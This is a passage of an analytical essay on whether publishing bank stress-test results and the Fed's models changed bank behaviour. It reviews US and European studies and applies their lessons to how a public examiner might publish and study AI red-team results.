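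Fed economists Guerrieri and Modugno see this as support for using stress tests to inform the public about banks' soundness. The direction of the effect supports them, but the effect is tiny. A fall of 0.4 basis points saves someone insuring $10 million of bank debt about $400 a year. This may also explain why Flannery and colleagues found no unusual movement in spreads after 2009. They measured the average size of the changes, so an effect this small would be hidden by daily fluctuations, while Guerrieri and Modugno matched each bank's change to its own result. Investors apparently learned something about banks' resilience from the first-stage results, but rarely enough to change their opinion much.

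### The European tests

Economists at the European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, found a similar pattern in Europe. *Does the disclosure of stress test results affect market behaviour?* (Durrani, Ponte Marques and colleagues, 2022) covers the tests of 2014, 2016, 2018 and 2021, with an average of 37 banks per year. Banks whose projected capital ratio at the end of the scenario was one percentage point higher had abnormal returns 0.34 percentage points higher on average. Returns on the day before publication had almost no relationship with the results, which suggests that the results had not leaked and that investors had not guessed them.

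They also sorted the banks into thirds by projected ratio:

| Result in the test | Average change in returns | Average change in volatility (variance) |
|---|---|---|
| Best third | +0.18 points | −28% |
| Worst third | −0.80 points | +19% |

A poor stress test result made investors less sure what a bank was worth and less willing to pay for it. A good result reassured them but moved the price much less.

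In a separate analysis of 43 euro area banks, investors reacted strongly to the results in 2014, when Europe was emerging from its debt crisis, less in 2016 and 2018, and more again during the pandemic. Durrani and colleagues suggest that in quiet years investors could predict the results fairly well. If an examiner's routine release draws little reaction, publishing may still be worthwhile, because the same release may be much more useful in a bad year.

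All these studies show that investors took the figures seriously, but they don't show that the figures were right. An inaccurate test would also move prices if investors trusted it or merely expected supervisors to act on it.

### When banks published their own tests

The evidence is less favourable for a group of mid-sized American banks. From 2015 to 2017, banks with $10 billion to $50 billion in assets had to run their own tests on the Fed's scenario and publish a summary. Between 51 and 58 banks published summaries each year, on different days. *Bank Stress Test Disclosures, Private Information Production, and Price Informativeness* (Heitz and Wheeler, 2021) compares them with smaller banks that never had to publish.

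Investors learned something new from these releases. Share prices moved more than usual around them, though the extra movement was only about half that around an earnings announcement. But after the requirement began, the average bank lost 0.8 of its roughly 16 stock analysts relative to the smaller banks, or about 5%. Most of the loss was among analysts who had already followed the bank for at least a year. The remaining analysts' forecasts became more alike without becoming significantly more accurate. By the researchers' measures, the forecasts also contained less information that each analyst had found independently.

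Prices also appeared to contain less information about individual banks. Heitz and Wheeler measured the proportion of a bank's share price movement that they could explain by movements in the market and the banking industry. A larger proportion means news about that bank has less influence. For a bank with the sample's average score, the change was equivalent to a rise in this proportion from about 26% to 31%.

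Heitz and Wheeler conclude that publishing the tests crowded out private research. If the tests had instead replaced what analysts used to find, at a lower cost, investors would have known how risky a bank's loans were. Its shares should then have followed the market more steadily than before, but they followed it slightly less steadily. If publication did crowd out private research, supervisors who read share prices for early signs of trouble would learn less from them.

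Flannery and colleagues found nearly the opposite for banks the Fed tested itself. Banks in the test since 2009 gained about four more analysts than other large banks did, and analysts' forecasts were no less accurate.

Size is one factor in whether an investment firm keeps covering a bank. A firm can hardly stop covering JPMorgan Chase, but it may drop a regional bank that is no longer profitable to cover.

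Who ran the test may also matter. The Fed's results gave analysts an outside estimate they could not produce themselves, and dividends depended on it, so clients had a reason to pay for help interpreting it. A mid-sized bank, by contrast, published its own estimate of its losses. Heitz and Wheeler cite a theoretical model in which investors do less research when a regulator publishes information they were already looking for, and may do more when it publishes information they could not have found themselves.

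Differences in method could also explain some of the gap. Flannery and colleagues compared the years after 2009 with a period that included the financial crisis, and the crisis may have drawn analysts to the biggest banks for reasons unrelated to the test. Heitz and Wheeler studied calmer years, but the smaller banks in their comparison had only about six analysts each. If investment firms had cut coverage by 5% everywhere, a bank with 16 analysts would have lost 0.8 and a bank with six would have lost 0.3. The comparison would then show a loss of half an analyst even if publication had no effect.

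That objection doesn't apply to the change in share prices, which Flannery and colleagues did not measure in the same way. Heitz and Wheeler also compared the mid-sized banks with Fed-tested ones. In that comparison, the mid-sized banks' relative loss of analysts was no longer statistically significant, but their share prices still became less informative. The comparison had only one year of data from before the requirement, so it cannot establish whether the Fed's involvement made the difference.

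### How accurate news can do harm

Economists had worried about crowding out before anyone measured it. Goldstein and Sapra (2013) list it among four possible costs of publication in *Should Banks' Stress Test Results be Disclosed?*, a review of the theory. The others are:

- Managers may choose loans that do well in the test over loans that are better for the bank.
- Investors and depositors may overreact to public news. Someone who thinks a bank is sound may still withdraw money if other people seem likely to.
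- Banks may stop sharing risks with one another once everybody knows which of them are weak.

Economists call the last of these the Hirshleifer effect, after Jack Hirshleifer, who described it in 1971. It is the least intuitive because learning something true can leave everyone worse off.

Suppose one of ten banks will lose $5 billion, nobody knows which, and any bank that loses more than $3 billion will fail. All ten would agree to split the loss, because each would then pay $0.5 billion and survive. But if a supervisor names the losing bank before they sign, the other nine have no reason to take part, and the named bank fails.

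Goldstein and Leitner (2013) modeled this trade-off in *Stress Tests and Information Disclosure*. In one version of the paper, they concluded that a regulator should disclose nothing in normal times and only part of what it knows in bad times.

The same ten banks show why partial disclosure can help. Suppose eight of them will each lose $5 billion. Splitting the total among all ten would cost each bank $4 billion and sink them all, so they make no deal and only the two sound banks survive. Naming all eight weak banks doesn't help, because the sound banks still won't share the losses. But if the supervisor names five of the weak banks and says only that three of the other five are also weak, the unnamed five can split their $15 billion in losses, lose $3 billion each, and all survive.

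This policy is harder to follow than to calculate, because a supervisor who publishes only in bad times signals a crisis by publishing. A supervisor who publishes every year and then stops may cause even more alarm.

Results that regulators withhold can also leak. On 24 April 2009, American regulators gave the banks their results and asked them to keep them secret for about ten days. In *Should bank stress test results be public*, Hennessey (2009) doubted that the secret would last. Keith Hennessey, who had been President George W. Bush's chief economic adviser until that January, thought publication had a small chance of causing a run and a much larger chance of leaving markets somewhat better informed. He added that policymakers tend to overestimate how much control they have.

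The American record contains little sign of the harm that the Hirshleifer effect predicts. Flannery and colleagues found that after publication began, tested banks' borrowing from other banks did not fall relative to that of untested banks. Banks that did badly on the tests did not lose a significant amount of this funding or pay more for it. The researchers also found no consistent shift by banks away from loans on which the Fed projected higher losses than the banks did.

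But few banks did badly in those years, and after 2008 banks had so much cash that they relied less on borrowing from each other. This evidence is therefore much more relevant to publishing results in good times than in a panic. The 2009 test took place in a panic, but the government had promised to supply any capital that investors would not.

Goldstein and Sapra favour publication overall, because they think it makes the financial system more stable even if it leads some banks to behave less efficiently. According to Chicago Booth's *Bank stress tests*, they also want supervisors to publish each bank's exposures by type of asset, country and maturity, so that investors can judge whether the bank "cheated" to pass. An AI examiner could likewise break down results by type of harm and type of attack. Readers could then see whether a low overall attack success rate came from reliable refusals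 or from many easy questions.

### Who would act on a published AI result?

Nobody can yet repeat the bank studies for AI, because no public body releases results for every large developer on the same tests and on a regular schedule. Researchers therefore still know little about whether published safety results change what customers buy, what insurers charge or what investors will pay. Bank shareholders' behaviour is weak evidence about any of these effects.

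Business customers, such as the British banks that now check models for themselves, seem the most likely to respond to published results. A buyer choosing between two similar models could use a result immediately if it covered the buyer's own use. For example, a company that needs an agent to read customers' emails will care about prompt injection, but very little about whether the model can help someone make a chemical weapon. Individual users are harder to predict, because some may prefer a model that refuses less and could even be attracted by a poor safety result.

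Insurers have a strong reason to read the results because they pay when things go wrong. But an attack success rate is only one of the three figures they need to estimate expected harm. They could use it to charge some customers more than others, or to refuse cover, well before they could calculate a fair price.

Investors may have less reason to react to AI red-team results than to bank stress test results. A bank's capital ratio directly affects its dividends and its risk of failure. A chatbot's test failures may have little effect on a large technology company's profits unless they lead to lost customers, lawsuits or a ban. A privately held developer has no daily share price for researchers to study.

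Attackers may act fastest, even if they doubt the overall score. An examiner can limit the danger by telling the developer first, allowing a fixed time for repairs, and then publishing the result by type of harm without the working prompts. Without a deadline, a developer could delay publication of bad results indefinitely by continuing to work on repairs.

Crowding out could also occur in AI. Academics, journalists and independent security researchers now find many of the weaknesses that developers miss, and some might lose interest or funding if an official score seemed conclusive. Heitz and Wheeler found crowding out where firms published their own tests, as California requires AI developers to do. That is a reason for caution about relying on companies' own reports, though evidence about bank analysts may not apply to AI researchers. If the theory they cite holds for AI, an official examiner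 would do best to concentrate on what outsiders cannot investigate, such as a model's behaviour without its safeguards or its usefulness to someone building a weapon.

An examiner could test the effects of publication by announcing release dates in advance and publishing different developers' results on different days, as happened by accident with the mid-sized banks. Researchers could then compare changes in each model's business use, insurance premiums and recorded attacks after its results were published with changes over the same period for models whose results were still unpublished. They would need to look at rises and falls separately, since a good result for one developer may win customers from another and leave the average unchanged.

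## Checking the effect: whether tested banks became more resilient

Researchers have studied whether stress tests made banks better able to survive a recession by looking at how much capital banks held after the tests, how risky their lending was, and how they coped when a recession came. But supervisors tested the banks, published the results, made many banks hold more capital, and questioned them more closely than before, all at the same time. Any of these changes could have made banks safer, so it is hard to tell what publication did by itself, which an examiner deciding whether to publish AI results needs to know.

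Not every exercise combined the four changes in the same way, which gives researchers something to compare.

| Exercise | Results out for each bank? | Effect on the capital a bank must hold | Closer questioning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US test, 2009 | Yes | Ten banks had to raise $75 billion | Yes |
| US annual tests since 2012 | Yes | A poor result could block dividends; since 2020 it has set the buffer | Yes |
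| European test, 2016, largest banks | Yes | Guidance that was not legally binding | Yes |
| European test, 2016, other large euro area banks | Mostly not | Guidance that was not legally binding | Yes |
| Euro area cyber test, 2024 | No | None directly | Yes |

### The rise in bank capital

Barr says large American banks have raised their capital ratios from roughly 5% to 12% or more since the financial crisis, and he credits the stress tests with part of the increase. He is probably right, but the ratios would have risen a good deal without the tests. In *Understanding the Effects of the U.S. Stress Tests*, Kohn and Liang (2019) point to new international capital rules, a surcharge on the banks that matter most to the world financial system, and banks' own wish to rebuild after the crisis. Both are former senior Fed officials, so they had no obvious reason to play down the tests.

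They find better evidence in what happened after 2014. Banks tend to let their capital ratios drift down when the economy is growing, because borrowers repay more reliably and loans look safer, but this time the ratios stayed level. Over the same years, the capital that banks needed above the minimum to pass the Fed's test rose from about 5% of risk-weighted assets to 6.25%. It rose partly because banks then had to show they could keep up their planned dividends and share buybacks throughout the test's hypothetical recession, and those plans grew with profits.

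The tests probably held capital up in the late 2010s, but they did so through a capital requirement, which the Fed could have calculated in private and sent to each bank by letter. The rise in capital is therefore very little evidence about the effect of publishing the results.

### The recapitalisation of 2009

The case that publication helped is stronger for 2009, when nine of the ten banks that were short of capital raised it privately and the Treasury supplied it to the tenth, GMAC. Barr reports that the cost of insuring large banks' debt fell back to its level before the worst of the crisis, although lending took longer to recover.

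Private investors were being asked to put money into banks they had avoided for months, so they needed a believable figure for how much each bank was short. A confidential order from a supervisor would not have given them one. Nine banks probably could not have raised the money so quickly if investors had still been guessing at the shortfalls.

There is no comparison group, because the government tested all of the largest banks, and smaller banks had different businesses and different chances of being rescued. The Treasury was also offering capital, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation was guaranteeing bank debt, and the Fed was lending on a huge scale. Nobody can separate the effect of publishing the figures from the effects of those measures.

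Even if publication was essential in 2009, the reason may not apply to AI. The banks needed outsiders' money to fix the problem, so outsiders had to know how large it was. A large AI developer with a poor red-team result mostly needs its own engineers' time. Publication might still push the developer to spend that time, but through embarrassment or lost customers.

### Safer loans at tested banks, riskier loans elsewhere

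A bank can also become more resilient by lending more cautiously. Kohn and Liang reviewed the American research and concluded that, on balance, tested banks had raised the interest they charged relative to untested banks and made fewer loans, especially risky ones. Most of the studies could not separate the effects of the tests from those of the other rules that large banks faced after the crisis.

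The Fed tests banks because they are big, so differences between tested and untested banks may reflect size rather than testing. In *Stress Tests and Small Business Lending*, Cortés, Demyanyk and colleagues (2018) avoided this problem by comparing 32 tested banking groups with one another. They measured how far each group's capital ratio fell under the severe scenario in the Fed's tests between 2012 and 2016. A bank whose ratio falls from 12% to 8% has more reason to change its lending than one whose ratio falls from 12% to 11%, because the bigger fall puts its dividends at risk.

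The researchers then looked at loans to small businesses. Banks charged about 0.4 percentage points more interest when their projected fall was one standard deviation larger, which is the typical gap between a bank and the average. That comes to $2,000 a year on a $500,000 loan. The increase was about 0.7 points on risky loans in places where the bank had a branch, and close to zero on safe loans.

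Where banks had no branch nearby, they mostly cut lending instead of charging more for loans. Their lending fell 2% more in the quarter of counties where jobs depend most on the national economy than in safer counties. Without a local branch manager who knows the borrower, a bank often can't judge how much to charge for a risky loan, so it lends less.

This looks like a real and fairly large reduction in risk at the banks the Fed was most worried about. But a bank with a large projected fall in capital usually makes riskier loans, and it may have had reasons unrelated to the stress test to charge more for them. Cortés and colleagues removed some of this problem by comparing banks' lending within the same county in the same year, so that a local slump could not explain the difference. They could not rule out the effects of publication or capital requirements, because every bank in the study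 had published results and dividends that depended on them.

Total small-business lending grew no more slowly in counties that had relied on the most affected banks than in other counties, because smaller banks outside the test took over the loans. Kohn and Liang suspect that those borrowers paid more than the big banks would have charged. Small banks also took on risks that large banks no longer wanted, and none of the studies they reviewed established whether the country was better off as a result. They doubt that the fall in lending at the tested banks was bad in itself, since banks had lent far too easily before 2008.

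The evidence on mortgages is thinner. Calem, Correa and Lee (2017) found that after the Fed's 2011 test, tested banks approved fewer "jumbo" mortgages, which are too large for the government-backed companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to buy. Banks with less capital cut back more. According to Kohn and Liang's review, the effect did not appear in other years, and other mortgage studies found either no effect or one that could not be attributed to the tests.

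### European banks tested in public and in private

Europe's 2016 stress test was the closest thing to an experiment on publication, though it wasn't designed as one. The EBA published detailed results for 51 large banks, 37 of them supervised by the ECB. The ECB ran the same test on another 56 banks it supervised, but generally kept their individual results confidential. Kok, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *The disciplining effect of supervisory scrutiny in the EU-wide stress test*, used the ECB's confidential records to track what both groups did next.

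They had complete data for 63 tested banks, 31 with published results and 32 without, and for 69 banks that the ECB had not tested. They measured risk by the average weight that capital rules put on a bank's loans and similar assets. A weight of 40% means €100 of lending counts as €40 of risk-weighted assets.

| Average risk weight | 2015 | 2017 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested banks | 43.7% | 39.8% | −3.9 points |
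| Untested banks | 48.4% | 47.2% | −1.2 points |

Risk weights fell in both groups, so the whole 3.9-point drop at tested banks can't be attributed to the test. Subtracting the change at untested banks leaves 2.7 points. This difference-in-differences estimate is valid only if risk weights would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the test. With adjustments for banks' size, finances and home country, the estimated reduction from being tested is 4.2 points, or about a tenth of the tested banks' initial risk weights.

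The average tested bank had €287 billion in assets, while the average untested one had €8.8 billion. To make the groups more similar in size, the researchers dropped the largest tested banks and the smallest untested ones in stages. The estimate mostly stayed between 3 and 5.5 points, although it lost statistical significance when only the 15 smallest tested banks were left. The researchers also tried measures that banks do not report to their supervisors. A credit-rating firm's estimates of the chance that a bank would default improved at tested banks relative to the others, but the proportion of loans in trouble and banks' capital relative to their total assets did not.

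Kok and colleagues then asked which part of the stress test had changed banks' behaviour. When a bank's projections are far from the ECB's, the ECB raises a "flag", and the bank has to change its figure or justify it. This process takes several months and up to three rounds. Banks that received more than the median number of flags about their loans cut their risk weights by 5.6 points more than other tested banks. The heavily flagged banks had not been riskier beforehand, so they did not simply have more risk to shed. But they may have had weaker models and might have been improving them anyway.

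The effect of publishing results is much less certain. Relative to untested banks, those with confidential results cut their risk weights by 3.1 points, and those with published results cut theirs by a further 2.6 points. The standard error on that further cut is 2.9 points, so the data are compatible with publication having any effect from lowering risk weights by about 8 points to raising them by about 3.

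Kok, Müller and colleagues (2023), in the journal version of the paper, conclude that publication had no disciplining effect like that of close supervision. That conclusion is too strong given the 2021 figures. As a rule of thumb, a study has an 80% chance of detecting an effect 2.8 times its standard error, which here is about 8 points, nearly twice the test's entire estimated effect. Publication could have had as large an effect as the rest of the test combined, and the study would probably have missed it.

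The two groups also differed in ways unrelated to publication. The EBA chose its banks by size, and analysts and journalists were already watching the biggest banks. The 2021 paper also points out that the published figures covered every kind of risk, while the study measured only credit risk. If investors made a bank reduce its bond trading, the study would not have detected it.

Capital requirements made no detectable difference either, since banks that received larger increases in capital guidance did not cut their risk weights more than other banks. American researchers have generally found the opposite, but American stress test results directly affected dividends, while European guidance in 2016 was only one product of a wider review. The journal version adds that close supervision worked only at banks that already had a strong risk-management culture, which suggests that questioning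 the worst performers closely may not reform them.

Some European evidence is less favourable. *The Effects of the EBA's Stress Testing Framework on Banks' Lending* covers 282 banks from 2006 to 2018 and links being tested to higher credit risk and cuts in some types of lending. This period includes the euro area's debt crisis, when many large banks' borrowers were in trouble whatever supervisors did, so the difference between its results and those of Kok and colleagues may reflect different circumstances more than a contradiction.

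One piece of American evidence favours publication, though it comes from interviews and not from a comparison. When the Fed could still veto banks' dividends, it publicly named the banks it had rejected for bad planning. Kohn and Liang interviewed 17 people who knew the tests well, and all thought the tests and these public verdicts had greatly improved how banks managed risk. Directors took more interest, and banks began to look at risks across the whole company instead of one division at a time. Many of the 17 had worked on the tests, either at the Fed or at a bank, so they may have been inclined to think the tests had helped. But a public rejection plausibly gets a board's attention faster than a private letter.

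### A test with no published results

If stress tests work because their results are published, a confidential test should achieve little. In 2024 the ECB ran a confidential test on all 109 large banks it supervises. The scenario assumed a successful cyberattack, and the banks had to show how they would restore their systems from backups. Each bank answered a 395-item questionnaire, and 28 had to carry out a live recovery while supervisors checked the work. The ECB published only an anonymized summary and promised that the results would not directly affect capital guidance, though serious weaknesses could count against a bank in its annual review.

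This is the bank exercise that most resembles an AI red-team examination, because it involves hostile attackers, computer systems and a result that can't be expressed as a capital ratio. *Disciplining digital risk* (Abidi, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) studied 96 of the banks, comparing 2019–2021 with 2023–2024. After the ECB announced the test in March 2023, the average bank increased its IT security spending by about 45%.

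That figure has no comparison group, because every large euro area bank was in the test. The EU had also just passed a law on financial firms' IT resilience, and banks would have spent money complying with it anyway. For a fairer comparison, the researchers identified "laggards", banks that had been spending less on security than their size, finances and exposure to attack would predict. The laggards increased their spending by 81% relative to the other banks. Nearly all of this increase came from the banks furthest behind, and only those that supervisors pursued closely during the test showed a significant increase.

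A bank that happens to spend unusually little for two years will often spend more later without any prompting, which could explain part of the catch-up. But the low-spending banks had not been gaining on their peers before the announcement, and they would be unlikely to all recover in the same year by chance.

Whether the extra money made the banks more secure is another question:

| Change from 2019–2021 to 2023–2024 | Laggards | Other banks |
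|---|---|---|
| Spending on IT security | +100% | +15% |
| Successful cyberattacks | −24% | −3% |
| Losses from cyberattacks | −34% | −67% |
| Time to detect an attack | +11% | −26% |
| Time to recover from an attack | +42% | +56% |

These are simple averages, before the adjustments behind the 81% figure. Only the difference in spending between the two groups is statistically distinguishable from chance. Recovery, which the ECB was testing, took longer afterwards in both groups, perhaps because attackers had become more sophisticated. Losses are especially hard to study because one disastrous attack can outweigh everything else in the sample. Before the test, the standard deviation of losses was nearly five times the average.

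Banks reacted strongly to a test whose results the public never saw, so an AI examiner with a regulator's powers could probably get developers to spend more on safety without publishing anything. Many AI examiners have no such powers, and publication may be the only pressure they can apply. Abidi and colleagues' study also gives a reason not to judge an examination by what developers spend afterwards, since the banks' two years of much higher spending had not produced a clear improvement in security.

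### The pandemic

When Kohn and Liang wrote in 2019, there had been no recession since the annual tests began, so nobody knew how tested banks would behave in one. The pandemic began a few months later, and American unemployment reached 14.8% in April 2020, compared with the 10% that the Fed normally assumes in its severe scenario.

In March, when frightened companies drew heavily on their existing credit lines, the large banks paid out. They still ended the year with higher capital ratios than they had started with, and none came close to failing.

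This doesn't prove that the tests worked, because most of the losses they prepare banks for never occurred. Congress passed a relief package of about $2.2 trillion in March. The government backed more than $500 billion of loans to small businesses that year and later forgave most of them. Millions of homeowners could postpone their mortgage payments, and the Fed cut interest rates to almost zero and supported the bond market. Unemployment fell quickly after April, and house prices rose instead of collapsing as they do in the Fed's scenarios.

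Capital ratios rose partly because banks paid less to shareholders. The eight largest American banks stopped buying back shares in March, and from the summer the Fed barred large banks from buybacks and capped their dividends. The ECB asked euro area banks to pay no dividends. A bank that keeps its profits will usually end the year with more capital, whether or not anybody has tested it.

Almost all American banks survived the 2020 recession, including those that were never stress-tested, so survival can't show which banks the tests strengthened. Only four of the country's roughly 5,000 banks failed in 2020, and none failed in 2021. At most, the events of 2020 show that large banks had enough capital to keep lending through a few frightening weeks, until governments removed most of the danger.

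### How to run the same study on AI systems

A researcher studying AI examinations would have the same difficulty separating the effects of the four changes. But mandatory AI examinations are still mostly proposals, so an examiner could plan the comparison from the start, an opportunity bank researchers didn't have.

The study needs an outcome from outside the examination. A separate team could attack the systems later, using new attacks and spending the same number of hours on each system. This is better than running the original attacks again a year later, which would take little work but would reward a developer who had only blocked those exact prompts. The team should not know which results the examiner had published, in case this makes it try harder on some systems than others. Many developers will have replaced the examined model by then, so the team should attack whatever customers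 are using.

Researchers should also count real incidents, because the public cares about them. They would need to divide the counts by how much people use each system, or the most popular system will look the most dangerous. Even then, incident rates alone are a poor measure of resilience. Publishing test results may attract attackers to a weakness and make victims and journalists more likely to report incidents, so recorded incidents could rise while the system was improving. The worst incidents will be too rare to compare, as the banks' cyber losses were. A year with few incidents may also be due more to police work or another company's fraud filters than to anything the developer did, much as banks in 2020 had a great deal of help from Congress.

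To isolate the effect of publication, the examiner would draw lots to decide which results to publish at once and which to hold back for a year, then examine every system in the same way and give every developer its full results. Grave dangers would have to stay outside the lottery, since users may need to know about them immediately. The examiner should hold the draw and tell developers the outcome before the examination, because a later draw would miss the effect of repairs made in anticipation of publication. Banks began spending more on security months before the ECB's cyber test started, and developers who expect publication may likewise do most of their repairs in advance.

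Both groups should face the same penalties and the same amount of follow-up. Otherwise the study could repeat the problem with the American bank tests, which always combined publication with capital requirements. The examiner should also record how many questions it asked each developer and how long the discussions lasted, because in Europe this kind of contact had the clearest link with reduced risk.

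The biggest obstacle is the small number of developers. Suppose an examiner publishes results for eight systems and holds back results for eight others, and a year later compares how much their attack success rates have changed. If those changes have a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, the comparison has this standard error:

8 × √(1/8 + 1/8) = 4 points

By the same rule of thumb as before, publication would have to reduce the success rate by about 11 points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. That is a very large reduction. Many useful improvements would be smaller, and the study would find no effect.

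The examiner could learn more from the same 16 systems by randomly choosing, for each one, which types of harm to publish results on. It might publish one system's results on fraud and cyberattacks and hold back those on weapons and self-harm, then do the reverse for the next system. Each system then serves as its own comparison, so differences in the quality of developers' engineers matter less.

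This design can also misjudge the effect of publication, in either direction. A developer embarrassed by its published fraud results may fix everything, in which case the unpublished harms improve too and publication looks less useful than it was. Or the developer may move engineers from weapons to fraud because only the fraud results are public, which makes publication look more useful than it was. Researchers could check for both by including a few systems whose results all stay confidential for the year.

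Anyone measuring the effect of AI red-team examinations should also track unexamined systems. When tested banks turned away risky small businesses, other banks took them on. If the examined chatbots become stricter, some of the people they refuse will go to smaller developers or run a downloaded model themselves. A study of only the examined systems would count all those refusals as successes.

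## Deciding how much of the test to reveal in advance

An examiner who plans to publish results must also decide how much to tell firms before the test. If firms know exactly what is coming, they can prepare for that and nothing else, but if they know too little, they can't tell what the examiner wants and outsiders can't check whether its methods are sound. For most of the 2010s the Fed kept the details of its supervisory model secret. It has now published them, over the objections of two people who used to oversee the test.

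### How the Fed's model became public

The Fed has long published each year's scenario before running the test, so the debate has mostly been about how much of the model to reveal. Until 2018 the Fed described its model only in broad terms, according to Duke University's *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020). In 2019 it began publishing some of the equations and the most important variables, along with the model's projections for made-up loan portfolios. Banks could then see which features of a loan mattered, but they still couldn't calculate their own results.

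In December 2024 the Fed announced that it would open its models and scenarios to public comment, and the banks' trade associations sued it the same month. Michelle Bowman, now the Fed's vice chair for supervision, later regretted that the Fed had acted "only after a lawsuit became inevitable" (quoted in *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework*). Barr agrees that the Fed was responding to the litigation but considers the change a mistake.

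The detailed proposal followed in October 2025. *Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability* (Aiken, Williams and colleagues, 2025), a memo to the Fed's board, lists what the Fed would publish: each model's equations, variables, coefficients, assumptions and limitations, and the alternatives that staff had considered. A coefficient is the number that determines how much a variable counts, such as how far projected card losses rise with each extra percentage point of unemployment. A bank with the coefficients and its own loan data can work out much of its result.

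Under the proposal, the Fed would also publish a draft scenario around 15 October each year, take comments for at least 30 days, and settle the final version by 15 February. It would seek comments on any "material" change to a model before using it, meaning a change that could move any one bank's projected capital ratio by at least 0.2 percentage points, or move all the banks' ratios by an average of at least 0.1 points, counting rises and falls alike. Only new models and conceptual changes qualify, so the Fed could apparently re-estimate a coefficient with another year of data without seeking comments.

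The Fed published the model documents online with the proposal, before the public had commented on whether it should disclose them. Barr (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, objected to this order because, if the comments showed that disclosure did more harm than good, the Fed could not take the documents back until the models had changed.

The first round of comments on a scenario drew only five, according to the Federal Reserve's *Review of Comments on Proposed 2026 Stress Test Scenarios*, and the final scenarios were much the same as the drafts. Comments on the models took longer to review. According to the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Stress Test Methodology* (2026), the 2026 test mostly reused the previous year's models during that review, and the Fed kept banks' old capital buffers in place. Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress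 Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, called this the stagnation he had warned about. One transitional year is weak evidence of stagnation, because the Fed had opened all its models to comment at once and won't normally have to.

On 30 September 2026 the Fed's board adopted the final rules by six votes to one, as Campbell reported. Barr voted against. In *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, Bao (鲍) describes the rules as largely the same as the proposals.

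### The case for publishing the model

Bowman argues that disclosure gives the public more assurance that the test reflects the risks banks really take. The banks add that disclosure makes the model more accurate and their own planning easier. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks and later joined the lawsuit, makes their argument most fully in *Stress Testing* (2024).

Its best point concerns errors. In 2023 two banks' capital requirements rose by more than four percentage points. The institute says this was apparently because the Fed had changed how it projected revenue at foreign banks' American subsidiaries, but outsiders had to infer the cause. The institute also complains that the Fed's model projects lower trading revenue when markets are volatile, although such revenue has usually risen with volatility. Anyone who can read the equation can raise such an objection,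 and the Fed can then correct the equation or defend it.

The institute also argues that the Fed's model must be poor because banks' own models generally project smaller losses. This argument is much weaker. Banks want their projected losses to be small, so we can't tell from the gap which model is wrong.

The institute argues that a bank facing an unpredictable test has to hold spare capital in case next year's result is worse, which raises the cost of its loans. Barr also expects banks to hold less spare capital once the test is predictable, but he counts this as a loss because that capital would help them in a real crisis. If the Fed thinks banks need the extra capital, it could require it openly, which would be easier to defend than relying on banks to hold it because they can't predict the test.

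The legal argument is that a regulator must let people see and comment on a requirement before imposing it. The institute compares the old stress test to a road where a secret algorithm sets the speed limit, so everyone drives slowly and some drivers get fined anyway. The banking lawyer Randall Guynn argued in 2019 that secrecy would eventually cost the Fed its political legitimacy and independence. He would allow secrecy only where openness would quickly cause specific and serious damage to the public, such as a financial panic, or where firms would otherwise refuse to hand over confidential business information.

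The speed-limit comparison misses part of the problem, because a driver who also knows where the cameras are can slow down for each one and speed the rest of the way. A bank can learn from the Fed's documents how the Fed treats risk in general, but it can also learn the equivalent of the camera locations, which is where the Fed's model measures risk badly.

The institute replies that ordinary capital rules are public too. They assign every loan a published risk weight, banks arrange their lending accordingly, and no regulator proposes to hide the weights. This is a good argument that a public rule can be useful even when banks game it. But regulators run a stress test partly to catch what the fixed weights miss, and if banks can arrange their lending to suit both, the stress test adds less to what the weights already do.

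### The case for keeping it secret

Daniel Tarullo, who guided the Fed's stress tests from 2009 to 2017, compares releasing the scenarios and the model's code to giving students the exam questions in advance. He makes the comparison in a 2024 working paper, which the Bank Policy Institute quotes at length to rebut it. In one of his examples, a model sorts borrowers into broad credit-score bands and treats everyone in a band alike, so a bank can lend to the riskiest people in each band while the model still applies the band's average loss rate.

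Suppose the model projects losses of 3% for all borrowers with scores between 700 and 750, when the true figures are 4% at the bottom of the band and 2% at the top. A bank that lends $10 billion only to people just above 700 will have projected losses of $300 million but actual losses of $400 million. The 3% average was accurate for the loans banks used to make, but it became too low once banks learned where the band began and chose borrowers accordingly.

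The institute answers that a flaw like this is a reason to repair the model, not to hide it. The Fed could use narrower bands, and supervisors could look into any sudden crowding at the edge of a band. That would help, but every workable model simplifies something, and Barr says the Fed's new models take less account of some details than the old ones did.

The institute also doubts that a bank would rearrange a three-to-five-year business plan to exploit a flaw the Fed might soon correct. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of its case. If the Fed must seek comments before making a material change, flaws will tend to last longer and be more worth exploiting.

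Barr's most original objection is that banks will use their comments to complain about the parts of the model that overstate their losses and keep quiet about the parts that understate them, so the model will drift toward lower loss estimates. He calls this a one-way ratchet.

It could happen even if every complaint were justified. Suppose the model contains ten errors that each make a bank's projected capital ratio 0.1 points too low, and ten that each make it 0.1 points too high. The errors cancel out, so the projection is right. Banks then find and prove the first ten, and the Fed corrects them all. The projected ratio is now a full point too high, even though each correction fixed a real error.

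The scenarios show little sign of a ratchet so far. SIFMA (2026), a securities industry association, says in a later letter that it and its allies commented on the 2026 drafts, yet the Fed changed little. The models are harder to judge. Barr calculates that the new credit, market and operational risk models would have raised projected capital ratios by about one percentage point in the 2024 or 2025 tests, or roughly $115 billion in all. Fed staff expected total requirements to stay about the same because changes to the revenue model would largely offset this effect. Barr doubts that the offset will last, since the revenue model will rely on banks' own estimates of some income and expenses. The offset could also change because, according to Bao, the Fed opened another comment period in September 2026 on how it models non-interest income, such as fees, which is part of revenue.

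The last objection is that public models stop changing. Tarullo estimates that a rule attracting serious comment takes at least six months. If the Fed noticed a new danger in January, it could not finish the rule before that June's results, so the danger would first count in the following June's test, seventeen months after the Fed noticed it. The institute thinks 60 days of comments would be enough for a model change, and points out that the Fed can act first and take comments afterwards in an emergency. Acting first seems workable for an obvious arithmetic mistake, but it would be harder to justify before a crisis, when staff only suspect a danger.

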